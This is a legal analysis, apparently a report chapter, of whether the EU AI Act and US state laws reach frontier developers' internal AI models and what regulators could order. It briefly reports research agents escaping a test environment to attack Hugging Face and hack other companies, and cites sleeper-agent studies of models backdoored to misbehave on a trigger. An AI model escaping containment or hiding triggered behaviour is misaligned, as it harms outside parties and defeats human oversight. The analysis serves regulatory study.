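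If the Commission used Recital 97's rule on integration to interpret the articles, it would also have to accept the recital's exception for inessential processes and the sentence about systemic risk that may limit that exception. A developer that argued that the recital has no force would lose the exception but would hardly need it, because without the recital the model would probably be outside the Act anyway.

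### When the internal model is a version of a released one

Another argument for coverage, independent of Recital 97, rests on the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Under these, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission took this broad view because developers keep modifying their models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and another begins. It also spares developers from preparing a new set of documents for every version.

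The same view could bring many internal models under the Act. Suppose the invented company sells a model in the EU, then trains it further for research and keeps the improved version for its own staff. On the Commission's approach, the improved version is part of the model the company has already placed on the market, rather than a new one. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout that model's life, including its use. It would apply whether the staff worked in Dublin or California, and whether or not the work was essential to a product.

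This is probably the Commission's simplest argument for applying the Act to an internal model that shares its pre-training run with a released one. It too rests on non-binding guidance, and a developer could object that a version with very different abilities that customers cannot access is, for safety purposes, a separate model. That objection might be awkward for a developer that had relied on the broad definition to avoid separate paperwork for its other versions.

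The release of an earlier model does not affect whether the Act covers a model from a new pre-training run, so the developer's plans for the new model become important. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before training is complete, once the developer can foresee that the model will cross the threshold. But the Commission describes this as a duty to report models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that intends to release the model in Europe would therefore have to notify early, and the duties would cover its internal use of the model before release. A developer that plans to use an equally capable model only internally could claim that it has nothing to notify.

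### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, the AI Office used these powers on 24 August to send leading AI companies formal requests about their security practices. The requests may well produce information about internal models, since companies protect released and unreleased weights with many of the same measures. But they do not settle whether the Act covers internal models, because a company that sells any model in the EU has to answer questions about that model anyway.

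The attack on Hugging Face raised the question more directly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. The paper concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that the company thinks the Act covers its internal models. It might have told the regulator out of caution, or because released models were involved too. Its report gave the internal model the broadest confirmed role, but not the only one. Andrš adds that an AI system that builds its own successors will often be a case of internal deployment.

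### Uses A, B and C

In the table, the invented company's model comes from a new pre-training run, and the company has no plans to release it. If the model instead came from the same run as one already on sale in the EU, the Commission's guidelines would bring it under the Act in all three uses.

| Use | The system | The model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coding assistant for all staff, including Dublin | Inside the Act: own use in the EU | Probably inside, through Recital 97 | Whether a recital can have this effect |
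| B. Research agents in California | Inside only if people in the EU use the output | Probably outside | The meaning of "in the Union" |
| C. Test version under evaluation | Outside while it is only under test | Outside | When testing becomes use |

In Use A, the system is easier to assess than the model. To keep the model outside the Act, the company would have to persuade a court either that Recital 97 has no effect, or both that writing product code is an inessential process and that the recital's sentence about systemic risk does not matter. It has a better chance with the first argument. It could also remove most of the basis for coverage by giving up the assistant in its Dublin office.

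In Use B, the model would remain outside the Act even if the argument about output succeeded. Article 2(1)(c) would cover the system because people in Dublin use its results. But Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market only when the provider makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, and using a system's results in Dublin is different from using the system there. The use that most worries researchers would therefore be subject, at most, to the Act's rules for systems, which require very little of a research agent, and the research exemptions could remove even those requirements.

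Use C is outside the Act mainly because the company has not yet put the system into service, and the Act excludes testing before then. But once engineers in Dublin give the test version work they would otherwise have done themselves, and keep the results, they are using it in the ordinary sense, whatever the company calls the activity. The company would then have to defend its position as in Use A.

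## How much internal use does the Act's research exemption remove?

Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, a developer can also argue in its defence that it uses the model for research. Three provisions exclude research from the Act, but they differ in what they exclude and for how long.

| Provision | What it excludes | When the exclusion ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models, with their output, that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development | When the system or model gets another purpose |
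| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development work on a system or model | When the developer places it on the market or puts it into service |
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping, which drop out of the definition of a general-purpose model | When the developer places the model on the market |

Pistillo distinguishes between Article 2(6), which can exclude a model that is a research tool, and Article 2(8), which excludes work on a model that is itself the subject of research. The distinction matters whenever one AI system helps to build another, because the first is then the tool and the second is the subject.

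Pistillo sees the research exemption in Article 2(8) as part of the Act's ordinary scope, not an exception to it, because the Act would not apply that early in development anyway. Under Recital 25, the company must comply once it puts the resulting system into service. Pistillo thinks the exemption could cover all the earlier work, from planning and experiments through pre-training to further training that refines the model, or only some of these stages. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

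A model excluded by Article 3(63) is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so none of the duties for such models apply. The article refers only to placing on the market, not to putting into service, so the length of the exclusion depends on the dispute over Recital 97. If a model counts as placed on the market once staff in the EU use a system built on it, the exclusion ends then. Otherwise, a developer could use a model for research for years without ever having a general-purpose model to report.

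Article 3(63) is also slightly more favourable to developers than Recital 97, which limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The article omits "sole". In both texts, "development" probably means development of the model itself, since "prototyping" describes a stage in making a product. A literal reading of the article might even cover a coding assistant, because writing software is a development activity, and would exclude a large share of the models that companies use internally.

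### The case for leaving research alone

According to Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, these provisions exist because the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Freedom of science has constitutional weight in the EU because Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint. The EU treaties also commit the Union to strengthening its scientific and technological base.

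Many researchers fear that the exemptions protect them too little. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act's documentation and compliance duties could apply to AI researchers in many cases, and describe these duties as a potential obstacle to science. A research group may train dozens of variants of a model in a week and discard most of them. A separate risk assessment for each would slow the work without protecting anyone.

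Safety research has a special claim to the exemption because some of it requires models that are deliberately made to misbehave. A duty to reduce the risks of such a model would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Kwon and Casper also accept that too narrow an exemption could burden legitimate research.

Pistillo suggests that the law may treat scientific research more lightly because controlled conditions limit the damage when an experiment goes wrong. That holds only if the conditions really are controlled, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a testing environment. The attack is a good reason to doubt an exemption that depends only on a company calling its work research, but a much weaker reason to regulate small experiments with models that have no access to the internet or to company systems.

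Exempt research remains subject to other law. Recital 25 of the Act requires all research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards and applicable EU law.

### What Article 2(6) requires

Article 2(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, exempts a system or model only if the developer built it specifically for scientific research, put it into service for that purpose, and has no other purpose for it. One of Pistillo's examples is a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies, so that scientists could study how brain, body and environment produce behaviour.

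A frontier model fits the exemption much less well, since its developer normally trains it to do many things. Under Recital 25, "any other AI system that may be used for the conduct of any research" remains subject to the Act, so a chatbot does not become exempt when a biologist uses it to plan an experiment.

Recital 109 is broader and exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. Under that wording, research use would be enough even if the company had trained the model to sell it. But a recital cannot widen the exemption in the article.

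The Act does not define "scientific", the hardest word in the exemption to interpret. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and excludes it from the Act only until the developer puts the resulting system into service or on the market. Pistillo infers that product-oriented research gets only the temporary exclusion in Article 2(8), not the lasting one in Article 2(6). He also suggests that "scientific research and development" may refer to scientific projects more generally, and not to AI research at all. On that view, the fruit fly model would still qualify, but many experiments on AI itself might not.

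### The comparison with chemicals law

To separate the two kinds of research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It defines product and process research as development work related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The EU's chemicals agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. The agency considers conditions controlled if the company has procedures to minimise human exposure and environmental risk, such as allowing only qualified staff to handle the substance and collecting the waste.

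Pistillo derives two tests from this, based on the scale of the research and its purpose. They make it fairly clear whether the exemption covers each of three kinds of AI work.

**A small model trained to study deception** probably meets both tests. Safety researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists breed for experiments. In one study that Pistillo cites, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when given a hidden trigger, then found that the behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers made these models to answer a question, and nobody would want to use them for anything else.

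The exemption is harder to apply when researchers start from a commercial model, as they often do. Under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the same provider is part of the same model, so a deliberately deceptive variant would legally be part of the model on sale. But Article 2(6) supports exempting the variant, because the company developed it specifically for research. Since the guidelines do not bind courts and the article does, the variant should probably be exempt.

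Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. For example, OpenAI trained models similar to its old GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the internal computations easier to separate. Models trained for such work are likely to qualify for the exemption because they are far too weak to sell and exist only for study. A commercial model would not qualify merely because researchers also examine its internals.

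**Agents that train a commercial successor** fail the test of purpose because their work leads directly to a product. They probably fail the test of scale too, if they run large training experiments on the company's main computing clusters. Kwon and Casper agree that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption. Pistillo's examples of product-oriented work are smaller but similar: finding training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, or making better use of the company's chips.

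The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scale is a poor test of whether work is scientific. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is one of the largest machines in the world, and the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson there had about 3,000 authors. In chemistry a weight limit makes some sense because larger quantities usually mean more exposure, but AI has no equally good measure. A small experiment with agents that can reach the internet may be more dangerous than a large one without internet access.

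Purpose is also hard to establish. Suppose an AI system devises a new way of training networks during what looks like scientific research, and the developer later adopts it for its commercial models. Almost any good research on AI methods could end up in a product this way, so the test works only if it is based on the purpose at the time of the research. That gives the company considerable freedom in how it describes its own work.

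Under Article 9 of REACH, a company can avoid registering a substance for five years while it does product research, but it must notify the chemicals agency, which can impose conditions on how the company handles the substance. The AI Act has no similar arrangement for product-oriented research on models. Such research is outside the Act until the developer puts the result into service or on the market, and then the ordinary rules apply.

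### The comparison with data protection law

A competing reading of the exemption draws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Michèle Finck, a law professor, draws a parallel between the GDPR and the AI Act in her 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. This reading favours developers because neither commercial motives nor scale would disqualify their work.

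Regulators have recently described the GDPR's concept in more detail. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, consulted on the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) until 25 June. According to Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026), published on 20 November, that draft was not yet final. It sets out six factors:

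- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to ethical standards;
- verifiable results that are open to scrutiny;
- researchers who can make scientific choices independently;
- the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- a potential contribution to science.

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. One that misses a factor can still qualify, but the organisation has to justify it. The draft gives the example of a start-up and a university studying bias in AI models, with ethical review and a peer-reviewed paper. The study qualifies even though the start-up may profit from the results. According to Legal 500, a documented project to test a new training method has a good claim to qualify, while routine optimisation to improve a product's commercial performance has a weak one.

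The research agents in Use B would do well on method and novelty. They would have trouble with openness, because the company keeps the results to itself. The draft allows for trade secrets, but companies are expected to reconcile them with scrutiny and sharing. The agents' aim is also a problem, because it is to produce the company's next model. The draft describes independence in terms of qualified researchers and people working under their supervision, and it is unclear whether agents that choose their own experiments would count. So even the broader concept would not automatically exempt them.

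The comparisons with the GDPR and REACH differ most for work that has both scientific and commercial aims. If a laboratory studies a new training method, publishes the results and also plans to use the method in its products, its work is probably scientific research under the GDPR and product-oriented research under Pistillo's reading of REACH.

The narrower concept seems better for the AI Act, mainly because qualifying as scientific research has different consequences under the two laws. The GDPR gives researchers some flexibility, for example to keep data longer, but it still applies to them and requires safeguards. A system exempt under Article 2(6) falls outside the AI Act entirely. EU courts also usually interpret exceptions narrowly, and the words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) have no counterpart in the GDPR's Recital 159. A companion chapter to Pistillo's, on Article 2 as a whole,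 is also more critical of the comparison with the GDPR. Still, the GDPR gives a good reason not to disqualify a study simply because a company paid for it.

The Commission may clarify the research exemption. Its website Interoperable Europe reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendments of July 2026 mainly concern other subjects, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

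### A commercial model inside a research-only system

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model for many purposes, then builds it into a system designed only for scientific research. The system appears to meet the conditions of Article 2(6), but the model does not. Pistillo notes that the article refers to "AI systems or AI models", and that "or" could mean each is exempt if it qualifies by itself. The companion chapter on Article 2 takes a different view of this case.

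On the simplest reading, the exemption covers the system but not the model. However, the model must still come under the Act somehow, and the Recital 97 route depends on the system. If the Act does not apply to that system, the developer can argue that the model never came under the Act either. The developer could then avoid the model rules by building a research-only system around its most capable model.

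A regulator could reply that the developer has still "put into service" the exempt system, since Article 2(6) itself describes it that way, and that this is the event Recital 97 refers to. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a recital, which would have to bring a model under the Act through a system that the articles expressly exclude. The developer's argument is probably better where the system truly serves only scientific research. It fails if staff also use the same model in another internal system, since that second system can bring the model under the Act.

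### When a test becomes daily use

The Article 2(8) exemption ends when the developer puts a system into service, which the Act defines as supply for "first use" for its intended purpose. This definition suggests a single identifiable moment. Kwon and Casper doubt that internal systems always have one, because a model can pass from experiment to routine use as staff give it more tasks and permissions. Anthropic's staff adopted Claude Opus 4.6 gradually in this way.

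The definition of intended purpose makes it harder to prove when the research exemption stops applying, because the definition refers to the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system that only employees use may have no sales materials and very little documentation. A company could describe it as experimental for months while engineers depend on it.

Read literally, "first use" favours the regulator, because one engineer doing real work with the system would end the exclusion. In practice, the regulator would need evidence of how staff use the system. A genuine test normally has a question to answer, a plan and an end date. If the activity has none of these and the system's output goes into products, it would be difficult to call it testing.

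The rule on real-world testing might narrow the exclusion further. When engineers try out a coding assistant on the company's actual products, they are no longer in a simulated environment, so the trial may already fall outside Article 2(8). However, the Act's detailed rules on such trials are aimed mainly at high-risk systems. They also do not fit agents that escape from a laboratory test, since nobody intended to test those agents in the real world.

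### What the exemptions mean for the three uses

None of the exemptions is likely to cover Use A, the coding assistant for all staff. Article 2(6) does not apply because the company did not develop the assistant solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) does not apply because it is already in service. Article 3(63) would help only if the model does not count as placed on the market, and in that case the company hardly needs an exemption.

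Use B, the research agents in California, has the best claim to be research in the everyday sense, but its legal claim to an exemption is weak. Article 2(6) does not exempt it because the work is product-oriented and the model also runs the coding assistant. The company's best argument is that the agents are developing the next model, which is not yet on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes "any" such activity. But that argument would exempt the agents themselves as well as their work, and Recital 25 keeps other AI systems used for research inside the Act. Pistillo's distinction leads to the same result, since it leaves the next model outside the Act for now but gives the agents building it no exemption. The agents may still be outside the Act because they run in California. If the company moved them to Dublin, it would lose that protection and could not count on the research exemptions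 to replace it.

A few agents in Use B might qualify for the exemption separately. If the company trained a model only to study deception or test interpretability methods, and ran it in isolation, Article 2(6) would probably exempt it wherever it ran.

Use C, the test version under evaluation, is the clearest case for exemption. Article 2(8) excludes the testing, and Article 3(63) excludes a model that is still only being tested. But the same company also uses the model in Dublin. If Use A counts as placing the model on the market, the Commission's guidelines would treat the test version as part of that model. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk would then cover the test version during testing, although the system being tested would remain outside the Act. The same reasoning would extend those duties to the model behind the agents in California.

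## If the Act applies, what could the European Commission order?

If the Act covers an internal model, for example because it comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission would have the same powers over it as over a released model. It would exercise them through its AI Office. National authorities could not intervene, because they supervise AI systems and the Act leaves general-purpose models to the Commission.

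| Provision | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether the provider complies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model itself | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Article 93(1)(a) | Request steps to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | When necessary and appropriate |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Request measures that reduce a risk | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern |
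| Article 93(3) | Make a provider's own promises binding | When the provider offers them during formal talks |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | After an infringement or a refusal |

Article 93 also includes restriction, withdrawal and recall, which presuppose supply to others.

### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is informal technical talks with providers, and it may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

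Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This power may be the most useful one over internal models, because outsiders rarely know that these models exist. The Commission could ask which unreleased models a company runs, what permissions they have and which incidents they have caused. If the company replied that the Act did not cover those models, the Commission could answer that it needed the information to check whether the company had notified every model it should have.

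Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a model provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request for information, whatever the request's title. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office's first requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates an AI system, a simple request is optional, although the company risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Article 101 makes no such exception for simple requests to model providers.

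### Testing the model itself

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint outside experts. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

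The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade site etailment. These would help with an internal model only if they reproduced the conditions in which staff use it, because much of the danger comes from the tools and permissions around the model, which a test of the model alone would miss.

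A developer may also move its staff to a newer model before an evaluation ends. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's cooperation. The Commission's broad definition of a model would help if the newer model came from the same pre-training run. Otherwise, the AI Office might have to start again.

### What happens if a provider refuses?

Every measure in Article 93 is worded as a "request", but these requests are in effect orders, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel,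 reduce or increase the fine.

A fine is the only sanction the Commission can impose. It cannot switch off a model or take control of the servers. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but only in a sentence about how to calculate the amount. The paragraph that grants the power to impose penalties covers only fines. A developer that valued its internal model at more than 3 percent of turnover might pay the fine rather than comply, though the Commission could probably treat continued refusal as a further infringement.

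The procedure is slow for an emergency. Before requesting a measure, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply, as in ordinary product safety law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows urgent interim measures, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models. Article 93(1)(b) also requires an evaluation first, so the Commission could not have acted as fast as OpenAI did when it shut down its training service in July.

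Article 93(1)(a) is of little use in such a case because it covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are in Article 55, so the Commission would have to enforce them through fines or Article 93(1)(b).

### Could mitigation include limits on internal use?

Article 93(1)(b), which does not mention the market, lets the Commission request "mitigation measures". The Act does not define the term, but Article 55 supports a reading that includes internal use. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The drafters would not have needed to list development and use separately if every relevant risk came from placing models on the market.

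Recital 110 also says that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend on its autonomy and access to tools. Its examples include models that copy themselves or train other models. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission similarly says of agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it classifies a model as carrying systemic risk.

On this reading, the Commission could ask a developer to take agents off the internet, or to have a person approve each training run the agents launch. It could also require staff to run the model only in a more secure environment, as OpenAI did with Astra on 7 August. These measures reduce a risk while leaving the model in use, so they fit the ordinary meaning of mitigation well.

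A complete ban on internal use is harder to justify. A developer would argue that the drafters put the remedies that stop a model in the next point of Article 93 and limited them to the market, so the Commission could not impose the same ban as "mitigation". The Commission would have a better case for a temporary suspension, for instance until the developer had repaired a faulty test environment. Every measure must also be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission would have to explain why narrower limits would not work.

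### What the Commission would have to find

The Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". This requires more than a general worry about advanced AI, but not proof that harm will occur. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and their customers. The impact can result from a model's reach or from its actual or foreseeable effects on matters such as safety, security and fundamental rights.

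An internal model has almost no reach, so the Commission would have to rely on foreseeable effects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, could have affected many companies that never dealt with OpenAI, because European developers use the platform too. Research agents could cause harm through the next model if they introduced a flaw that the developer failed to notice before selling that model in the EU. The Commission would need evidence that this was a real possibility for the model it had tested. METR's spring finding on small rogue deployments might not have been enough without some link to effects in Europe.

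### Could the Commission require deletion?

The Commission probably could not order a developer to delete a model, except in an extreme case. Deleting a model removes the risk from it, and the text of Article 93(1)(b) does not rule it out. But EU legislators provided for destruction in the 2019 product safety regulation and left it out of Article 93, which suggests the omission was deliberate.

A developer could also propose something less drastic than deletion, such as encrypting the weights and storing them offline. Researchers could then study the model under supervision. If the Court later annulled a request for deletion, the developer could not recover the deleted model, although it could train another at great cost. To justify deletion, the Commission would have to show that no form of storage was safe enough, perhaps because the developer had repeatedly failed to prevent theft or escape.

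### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue under Article 93. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the European Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

Binding commitments may be the most realistic way to restrict internal models. The developer avoids a long dispute and a possible fine, and the Commission avoids having to prove that the word "mitigation" covers internal use. OpenAI's steps of July and August could have been made binding commitments, which could have given the Commission a say in when the two-week pause ended or when staff could run Astra outside the secure environments.

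Such a commitment could be awkward to enforce. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure the Commission *requested*, whereas a commitment is offered by the provider. The Commission would have to either argue that breaking the commitment infringes the Act more generally or formally request the measure.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help providers meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report by the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

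The safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Under Measure 4.2, signatories continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take steps such as adding safeguards, and then assess the model again. Read literally, the measure would require a company whose internal model failed this test to stop staff from using it until the company had reduced the risk. This is the closest EU rules come to an express duty to halt internal use. However, each company applies its own criteria, and several of the steps listed in the measure, such as withdrawal and recall, concern a model's availability on the market.

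Signing the Code is voluntary and gives the Commission no new powers. The Act lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply, but Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that, under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The firm also finds it unclear whether the Commission would hold back from enforcement against a signatory after a serious incident. If a signatory ignored Measure 4.2, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, using the broken commitment as evidence, but not for breaching the Code itself. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

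The Code gives the AI Office much less information about internal models than about released ones. As Kwon and Casper note, signatories owe a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For internal systems, the main document is a general framework that describes how the company manages risk. This follows from the Act, whose first article describes the rules on general-purpose models as rules for placing them "on the market". The Code could not easily add a reporting duty that the Act lacks. It is also easier to report on a finished version than on a model that changes every week.

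Kwon and Casper, however, read the duty to report serious incidents as covering the whole life of a model. A company might also have to update its report on a released model if an internal version became much more capable. But the company decides whether a change is important enough to undermine its earlier safety case.

### The new powers over AI systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under Article 75 of the amended Act, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises the deployers of those systems if they are the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. Internal use fits this description almost exactly, and it no longer matters whether the Dublin office is a separate Irish company.

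These powers apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Article 75 refers to decisions that restrict a system from being "put into service", and requires the AI Office to notify the national authority before taking one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, an online copy of the new provision, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it and keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and, where necessary, ask national authorities for police help. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments. It has none of these inspection powers under the separate rules for models.

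The Omnibus also gives the AI Office the power to order the corrective actions listed in the 2019 product safety regulation, which expressly include destroying a system. After such an order, the developer could still build a new system around the same model, unless the AI Office persuaded a court that the order covered the model too.

A breach would be hard to find, because these powers exist to enforce the Act's rules on systems. The Commission says that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories can be put into service or used in the EU "without any requirements". When the Act was first proposed, officials estimated that 85 percent of all systems would be in this group, which normally includes coding assistants. The transparency rules may require some internal assistants to mark the text they generate, but the AI Office could hardly justify shutting down a research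 tool because its output lacked a watermark.

**High-risk rules** could apply if the company used the assistant to monitor and evaluate its engineers, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The Omnibus postponed most of these requirements (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), and those for employment do not apply until December 2027. They concern the treatment of the engineers more than the risk that agents escape.

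The bans on **prohibited practices** already apply, and they cover use as well as sale. A company may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). None of the bans covers autonomous research or loss of control over agents, and Slaughter and May note that extending the list would require new legislation.

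The new powers might still help indirectly. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the rules on models. Evidence that officials found while inspecting an internal system could therefore support a case about the model inside it. A developer would object if the AI Office had opened the inspection solely to gather evidence about the model.

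### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler and Wright. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission made the requests public, since Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, posted about them that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

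Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than thirty companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties. Arab48 stresses that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

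In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) relayed a Euronews report (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Constantin added that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

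"Investigating" probably meant gathering information. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. A few days later Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that such requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

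The new questions bear more directly on internal use than the August ones. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. An honest answer about Hugging Face would have to include the internal research model. If OpenAI gave that information without objecting, the Commission would learn a good deal about the model, but OpenAI would not have conceded that the Act covers it.

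On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on developments including the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As far as is known, by early December the Office had not formally evaluated any model under Article 92, requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a model provider, so the powers that could limit internal use were still untested.

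### Servers outside the EU

Under Article 75a, AI Office officials can enter only premises "located in the Union". They could visit the invented company's Dublin office and question its engineers, but they could not enter a data centre in California without the consent of the US authorities. The Commission can still request information or access from a foreign provider, and can fine it. If the provider does not pay, the Commission can collect the fine from its assets in the EU.

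It is less clear whether a mitigation measure could cover computers in California. Article 93 does not limit mitigation to servers in Europe, and EU competition law gives some support for reading it broadly. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could act against conduct abroad that would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The Commission would probably have to design its measure around the risk to Europe. It could more easily justify a requirement to keep agents off the public internet than a general limit on the company's research in the United States.

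For **Use B**, the research agents in California, the Commission's best option is therefore to require a specific safeguard on the agents' permissions, backed by the threat of a fine. The requirement would also have to cover other models that might take over the work, as they did at OpenAI in August. If the company refused, the Commission's main leverage would be the company's sales in Europe.

**Use A**, the coding assistant for all staff, is easier to control because some of its users are in Dublin. The AI Office could inspect the Dublin office, test the model and request tighter permissions or better monitoring. But the company could respond by withdrawing the assistant from only its Irish staff.

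With **Use C**, the test version under evaluation, the Commission could ask for stronger isolation of the test environment, since a failure of isolation led to the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could not sensibly prohibit all testing, because Article 55 requires providers to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

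## Can California, New York or Illinois stop an internal model?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers that explicitly mentions internal use. The laws require the largest developers to assess the risks of using models internally and to send the state regular summaries. None lets an official order a developer to stop using a model. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, would have to ask a court for that order under older, more general laws. No court is known to have ruled on such a request.

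### What the laws require for internal use

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer is one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

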